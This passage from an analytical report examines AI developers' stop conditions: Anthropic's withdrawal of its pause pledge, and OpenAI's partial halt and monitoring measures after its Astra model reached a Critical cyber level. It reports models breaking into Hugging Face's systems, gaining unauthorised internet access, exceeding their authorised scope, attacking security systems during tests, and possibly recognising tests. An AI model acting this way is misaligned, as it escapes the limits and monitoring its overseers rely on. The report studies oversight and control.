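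These provisions turn a published promise into a legal duty. They don't set the threshold or require the developer to promise a halt. The law may therefore discourage specific promises, because a developer that writes "we will stop at this level" must stop there, while one that writes "we will assess whether the risk is acceptable" only has to carry out an assessment.

OpenAI now has two documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the Preparedness Framework. Only the *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under the California law. It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the European code. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

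The newer document covers smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its highest cyber tier describes almost exactly the same abilities as the Critical threshold. But OpenAI's clearest stop condition, the instruction to halt further development, appears only in the older document and not in the newer one, which the company has designated for legal compliance. In the newer document, OpenAI says that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve a model for continued development if the risk is acceptable. That implies a limit on development without saying that work must stop. OpenAI says it separated the documents because the laws use different definitions of risk, and that may be the only reason.

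The newer framework has stricter rules for amendments. OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and present them to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risk might no longer hold. If the company writes those conditions precisely, they could serve as tripwires after release.

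The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a halt. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or are likely to become unacceptable soon, they must take appropriate measures before proceeding.

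This rule covers development as well as release. To continue, a company must judge that the risks are acceptable, and a lack of proof that its model is dangerous isn't enough. If it later has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined, it must update its report on the model. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. But the code doesn't name a capability at which every developer must stop. Each company defines its own tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so one signatory might halt while another with an equally dangerous model continues.

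## Why did Anthropic withdraw its commitment to pause?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause work on a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as its models approached the more demanding thresholds. It argued mainly that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that the commitment gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous.

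### Safety levels and an escape clause

The policy sorted safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs, and matched them to what a model could do. ASL-3 requires stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the February revision that it defined these two levels in detail but deliberately left the higher ones largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need. The commitment to pause still stood in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

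A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained an escape clause, which grew broader over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. From the second version on, the clause no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and it would then press the US government to regulate. Every commitment in the policy had become conditional, although the headline promise still sounded absolute.

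METR, which had worked with Karnofsky on the idea of such policies, suggested that a company using an escape clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe and that it was going ahead anyway. An override made this way would at least have warned them.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how often the company has amended the rest of the policy.

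| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold; allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define each level's tests by the time models reach the level below |
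| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Withdraws the commitment to pause; introduces Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's trustees request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
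| 3.4 | July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of the early changes followed small breaches. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it completed one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area didn't design its tests to establish the required safety buffer. It judged that none of this had put safety at much risk. The new version allowed more time between tests. It also dropped the requirement for a fixed-size buffer, because Anthropic's methods couldn't measure one with confidence. That uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust the old figure, but it calls for a larger buffer, not the informal estimates that Anthropic adopted instead.

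### Crossing a threshold in doubt

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly against people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Its models had passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the models were dangerous. Anthropic therefore followed the stricter of the two rules described earlier, under which a developer must respond unless it can rule out the danger. The cost rule supports this choice, because Anthropic found that it could afford the safeguards.

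Better evidence was hard to get. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, the doubt left it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which a careful company has enough evidence to justify protecting its own models but not enough to convince anyone else. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect that one threshold could come early enough to prevent harm and late enough to win support for global action.

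Anthropic also made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet in the month it took effect. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard had to protect against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and some believed that it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it settled the question just before declaring that it met the standard, which invites the suspicion that the deadline influenced its answer.

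### What the policy did inside the company

Karnofsky has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on the policy, so he is assessing his employer and defending his own revision. His account is still valuable because few insiders have described how a stop condition affects an AI company, and because some of it is unflattering.

Karnofsky counts protection against jailbreaks as the policy's clearest success. Anthropic screens conversations with *classifiers*, separate AI models that look for and block dangerous content in users' requests and Claude's answers. Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them cheap and fast, other staff to decide which customers deserved exemptions, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and some of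 them doubted the danger. The published standard gave them a common goal that leadership supported. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, although he isn't sure that the result justified all the effort.

The policy prompted Anthropic to build up its security work and to limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out a file as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights distracted from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

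Karnofsky thought the policy did harm at the higher levels. Anthropic's staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers. When he wrote, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be the same. RAND has described its top security standard as "currently not possible". Faced with a goal they couldn't reach, staff lost the urgency they had shown over ASL-3 and chose between long shots and gradual improvements.

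If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would also have to stop or slow down, which would hurt the company badly and, Karnofsky thinks, do the public little good. He therefore felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

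Anthropic made one of those decisions on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. It conceded that this ability was becoming harder to rule out, and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was much of what the threshold would have required. Version 3 then replaced this threshold with a more demanding one. This does not show that the determination was wrong, but Anthropic was judging from subjective evidence whether the model had crossed a threshold that would have placed requirements on Anthropic itself. The bank lenders in McNamara and colleagues' study were in the same position when they put off downgrading their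 borrowers.

A company can relieve that pressure by letting somebody else make the assessment or by removing the consequence. Anthropic removed the consequence, its commitment to pause, which makes sense only if a pause would have achieved too little to justify keeping the commitment.

### Would a rival follow?

Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. In version 3.4, it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

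A simple example shows what the argument depends on. Anthropic and one rival can each pause or continue. Each cell gives illustrative payoffs, Anthropic's first and then the rival's, and T is the payoff to a developer that continues while the other pauses.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **Anthropic continues** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T is 4, a rival that knows Anthropic will pause gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing, so it continues. Anthropic then gets 0, when it could have had 1 by continuing too. If T is 2, the rival does better by pausing, and both companies get 3. Without a commitment they might both have continued, since neither wants to be the only one to stop. The commitment therefore helps only if the rival would rather pause when it knows Anthropic will.

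Anthropic doesn't need to be sure which kind of rival it faces. If the rival will follow with probability r, a commitment to pause is worth 3r on average, compared with 1 if both continue, so committing is better when r is above one-third. The required probability rises with the number of rivals. If there are three, each deciding independently, and the pause fails if any one of them continues, each must be about 70% likely to follow.

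Anthropic assumes that T is high. Karnofsky says that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also denies that developers are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, the version with a T of 4, in which each gains by continuing although both would be better off if both paused. If some rivals would rather race than have everyone pause, the table's 3 for a joint pause is too high for them, and no promise by Anthropic would persuade them to pause.

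There is little evidence about how rivals would respond to a pause, and nobody had tested this when Anthropic withdrew its commitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and some companies followed it in adding classifiers against biological weapons. But a framework is far less of a burden than a long delay, so this shows only that rivals will follow when the burden is small. On the other side, Anthropic points to a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth over regulation. That makes a government less likely to turn one company's pause into a general one, but it doesn't show how rivals would respond.

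Anthropic's own theory of influence gives a reason to doubt that T is high. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because recruits, customers and the media reward them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always take an interest after hearing it a few times. If this pressure is as strong as he claims, a rival that carried on alone would gain less than it hoped. However, the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic leads by building ever more capable models, so it encourages others to race on capability as well as on safety.

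The argument also depends on Anthropic's payoff of 0 for pausing alone. If having one fewer company at the frontier made the world slightly safer, that payoff might be 2, and Anthropic should pause even if its rival continued. Anthropic places a high value on its safety research and influence, perhaps rightly. But pausing alone is also the worst outcome for its business, so it isn't well placed to judge that value.

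In theory, a conditional promise works better than either pausing alone or promising nothing. Suppose Anthropic commits to pause if, and only if, the rival does. The rival then gets 3 if it pauses, since both pause, and 1 if it continues, since both continue. It pauses even if T is 4, because it can no longer continue alone. But this requires each company to see what the other is doing, and the rival to trust Anthropic to keep its word when breaking it would get Anthropic 4.

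### What version 3 promises instead

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep the risks low.

| If AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
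| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level thieves |
| Carry out sabotage from a trusted position, for instance inside an AI company | Report on the systems' abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that they won't sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely |
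| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Explore stronger security, keep and analyse records of AI development, test the models' behaviour, and publish findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders and the goals of the AI systems themselves |

Parts of Anthropic's plan come from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company doesn't treat as hard commitments. Williams and Freund stress that the company hasn't lowered any existing safeguard. But it has weakened its promises about future ones, and they find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plan.

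Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the threshold in the last row of the table. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

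The second of these commitments is close to the conditional promise in the example, but a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. It therefore doesn't cover the case that worries people most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is reckless. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The commitment's wording is less strict than that, since the competitor doesn't need to have released its model yet.

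The new rules also change what happens when Anthropic knows too little about its rivals. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. They note that it now starts from a lower level and tightens its safeguards if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches might often lead to the same decision. But suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 60% chance that no rival is close. Under the old policy, it would have had a poor case for using the escape clause, so it would have had to keep the strict safeguards. Under the new one, 60% is hardly "clear evidence" of a lead, so it need not delay. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

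*Risk Reports* are meant to make up for some of this. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. It must set out its evidence, say whether it believes a model has crossed any of the thresholds, compare its safeguards with its recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to make its case on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and another is that any catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. The same chapter lists reasons why the claims might fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic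 believes. Outsiders can challenge a case like this more easily than a bare statement that a model is below a threshold.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk is acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve the report. This makes it harder to use the competition argument quietly than it was under the footnote. Outside review is required only if the trustees ask for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions.

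Removing the automatic pause has also made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a high risk, as Karnofsky intended. But reporting that a model is dangerous could still alarm customers, regulators and investors. Anthropic writes the reports and usually decides how much to reveal, so some of the old pressure to understate risk remains.

### A broken promise?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, is one of the more detailed statements from Anthropic's critics. He thanks the company for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises, but says that it still broke them, that people had relied on them, and that this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. In a companion post, he describes version 3 as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, which leaves everything to trust. He agrees with Peter Wildeford, another commentator,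 that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might, particularly if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He says the policy was mainly meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks, and that a long voluntary pause was never a main aim. He answers the complaint that a company can revise such a policy whenever it likes by saying that he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

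Critics also asked why Anthropic didn't keep the commitment until it had to use the escape clause. Karnofsky thinks waiting would have sent a worse message. The evidence of danger would probably still have been ambiguous, so the announcement would have alarmed nobody, and other companies would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He expects that pausing alone in the current climate would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

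That last point is a serious argument against any stop condition, but it is weaker against a promise that already had an escape clause. Karnofsky also says that no leading company would have slowed down much because of such a policy, and that the prospect of having to slow down distorted Anthropic's judgement. Both can be true if breaking the promise would also have harmed Anthropic. But in that case the promise did constrain Anthropic to some extent, and withdrawing it removed that constraint as well as the distortion.

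Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and offered more transparency instead, which they consider the best option. They agree with Anthropic that competition is a real problem, and they had never thought the company likely to pause.

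They still consider the withdrawal a real loss. A company that went ahead despite its commitment would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a pause would have been a believable sign of danger because it would have hurt the company. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment won't get the same reaction. They think Anthropic could have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. Meta's April 2026 framework softened its wording about halting development, which is consistent with that fear, but it also made Meta's threshold stricter.

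### Pausing without a commitment

Within months, Anthropic paused some of its work even though no commitment required it. In a post of 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted only the first proposal on its own, and has since begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could supply some of the independent judgement that version 3 rarely requires.

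More restrictions followed in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic set itself a deadline for publishing policy proposals on the speed of AI research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that relays Financial Times reporting, says that Anthropic activated part of the Responsible Scaling Policy just before its shares began trading on 19 November. The article doesn't make clear how much this step restricted the company.

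On 30 November, Amodei announced a larger slowdown. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one from November to January. It planned to use the extra six weeks to transfer technical staff to safety work and install computing systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" but said no particular safety or security risk had prompted the six-week postponement.

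These pauses show that Anthropic will give up some time and money without a rule forcing it to, even when its new shareholders are watching. They don't show that the old commitment was unnecessary, because the company chose when to slow down and for how long, and a stop condition matters most when the people in charge would rather carry on. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Of the six parts of a stop condition, that promise includes the response and, by implication, the decider, but no indicator, threshold or date.

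Amodei wants to solve the competition problem with laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. Williams and Freund had complained in the spring that a company that blamed the lack of collective action should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. If such laws applied to all its serious competitors, Anthropic could no longer object that it would be pausing alone.

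## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its halt threshold?

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before having to act on the pledge. OpenAI still had its instruction to "halt further development" in August 2026, when tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run three weeks after the first warning and began releasing Astra six days later. This complied with the instruction only if the instruction is read leniently, and OpenAI's announcements from those weeks don't contain a full version of the safeguard standard that was supposed to end the halt.

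### From warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any work involving Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

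OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the fullest account of what had stopped. Some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new requirements and was going ahead, while "a significant number" of other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), which it restarted on 28 August.

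On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had found two previously unknown flaws during one test. In expert-led assessments, it had also found and exploited flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. The framework doesn't define how many such systems are enough, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it rated the model Critical. By then, though, OpenAI considered its safeguards ready, so the rating was less of a burden than it would have been in early August.

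| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Compared with the instruction to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level; paused Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | A partial stop, since work that met the controls continued |
| 18 August | Announced new rules for training; kept its largest run on hold | Some of Astra's training and evaluation continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | The main stop ended four days before OpenAI confirmed the level |
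| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level; still held back some smaller experimental runs | No new halt, because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted | The framework allows release if the safeguards are sufficient |

### A partial halt

OpenAI hasn't explained in these posts how it read its framework's instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow down Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

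One defence OpenAI could offer for the milder response is that the instruction applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September. For a model that it only expects to reach that level, OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development and "extreme caution", which fairly describes what it did. But if a halt begins only when the company decides that a model has reached the level, the company can delay the halt by taking longer to decide. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this deliberately, and it says it used the time to gather evidence. Still, 25 days passed between the warning and the decision, and by then the largest run had resumed.

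The second defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so it ended on the day of the warning, when OpenAI listed its new controls. But OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it held back the larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment, so it was still working out part of the standard after smaller-scale work had resumed.

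On the strictest reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until the whole standard existed. But OpenAI has to run the model to test its safeguards, so a total halt could have delayed the work needed to lift the halt. OpenAI described its smaller-scale training in August as a way to study how models behaved and to check the safeguards, but it did not say that only such work could continue. If the framework had listed the permitted exceptions in advance, outsiders could have judged whether OpenAI kept to them.

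OpenAI read the instruction strictly in one respect, because the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, which the instruction doesn't clearly cover.

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two measures clearly followed from the threshold. From 7 August OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, whereas its general rule covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra because the model might be Critical. Neither measure is a halt, though OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covers.

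### What counted as safe enough

OpenAI did not update the framework before Astra reached the Critical level, so the document still had no examples of safeguards for a Critical model. The nearest substitute is a passage in *Path to Astra* that says safeguards must cover severe harm caused by a malicious user or by the model's own unauthorised actions. The model could take such actions during development as well as after release. The August posts add requirements for OpenAI's own systems. For example, a breach of one job or service must not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access.

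These passages describe kinds of protection but mostly don't specify how well each one must work. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it published some of the measurements without the thresholds. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI had required 90%, 95% or no particular figure. Other layers of protection may catch many of the remaining requests, but OpenAI's post doesn't include a figure for all the layers together.

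OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, a model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report on a later model, says this still worries OpenAI.

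The August rules contain one fairly complete stop condition, for individual training and testing jobs. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule specifies an indicator, a deadline, a response and the people who decide, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. OpenAI published nothing as definite about when it could resume Astra's development as a whole.

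OpenAI also didn't say who approved the restart. Under the framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated had the final say. None of the three posts mentions the Safety Advisory Group or says whether the board reviewed the decision. Whoever made it had a commercial reason to move quickly, because OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026).

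Outsiders could check how dangerous the model was more easily than they could check the halt. When a model finds an unknown flaw, OpenAI can report it to the software's makers, who can confirm that it is real. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports, for example, that Mozilla rated 81 flaws in its Firefox browser as high severity after OpenAI's researchers found them with GPT-6 Cyber. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of which jobs it had paused and whether those that continued met the new controls. OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and safety organisations, but the promise was about testing Astra's capabilities rather than checking the halt.

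Critics also had little time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had declined to give a release date. The release began two days later. OpenAI had saved much of the detail about its safeguard tests for a document due at launch, so critics could not examine that evidence before the decision.

OpenAI later agreed to closer scrutiny. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person Apollo team will work within OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.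 Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. It also began more than ten weeks after Astra's release, so even a critical report could not have affected that decision.

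### Stops with other causes

OpenAI held back work three other times between July and October because of how its models had behaved, not because one had reached a capability threshold.

| Cause | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face incident in July | At first, running leading models in its research systems with certain tools; later, reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The training resumed after two weeks |
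| An incident during training on 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed in October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of alignment standards | The release planned for October | OpenAI shelved the model |

The two-week training pause was separate from the halt over Astra, though OpenAI announced both in the same post on 18 August. *Path to Astra* ties the pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI had not rated the model responsible for the incident as Critical, and it wasn't monitoring that model either. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed the lack of monitoring to the company having underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

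The break-in shows that a model can do damage during development before it reaches the level at which development must stop. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had set the Critical threshold too high, because the break-in was far smaller than the disasters the framework covers.

In the September incident, a model in training gained limited access to the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider, it resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet. This pause came closer to a halt in development than anything OpenAI announced when Astra reached the threshold. This may be because an incident is harder to dispute than whether a model has reached a capability level, which people can argue about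 for weeks. But an incident reveals a danger only after something has gone wrong, so a company that waits for one is relying on the first to be mild.

In the last case, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's intended successor, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so a newer version does not necessarily behave better. A capability threshold would not have caught this problem, because two models with the same abilities can differ in how well they stay within limits.

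### The promised rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* took this to mean that OpenAI was preparing another version. No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December, and none was among the newest posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page in early November.

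The delay matters because the old instruction to halt can apply only once in each area. Once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, a more capable model needs sufficient safeguards but doesn't require a halt first. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its next Critical model, to a small group of vetted customers. The Insider reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting security flaws, compared with 42.4% for Astra. The framework has no level above Critical, so further advances in cyber capabilities won't reach a new threshold that requires OpenAI to stop.

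In the meantime OpenAI has described new practices outside the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still developing a framework to codify the practice. If it became binding, OpenAI would have to stop a training run unless somebody had made the case for continuing, even if it had not yet reached a conclusion about the danger.

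OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and public release. During research, models train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by the public.

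Of OpenAI's rules, the automatic stop is most like the automatic sale in the Konstanz experiment, because the work ends unless somebody restarts it. For other cases, OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but it doesn't speed up the steps before that order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and the teams then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those limits still apply, an hour could pass after detection before anyone gives the order.

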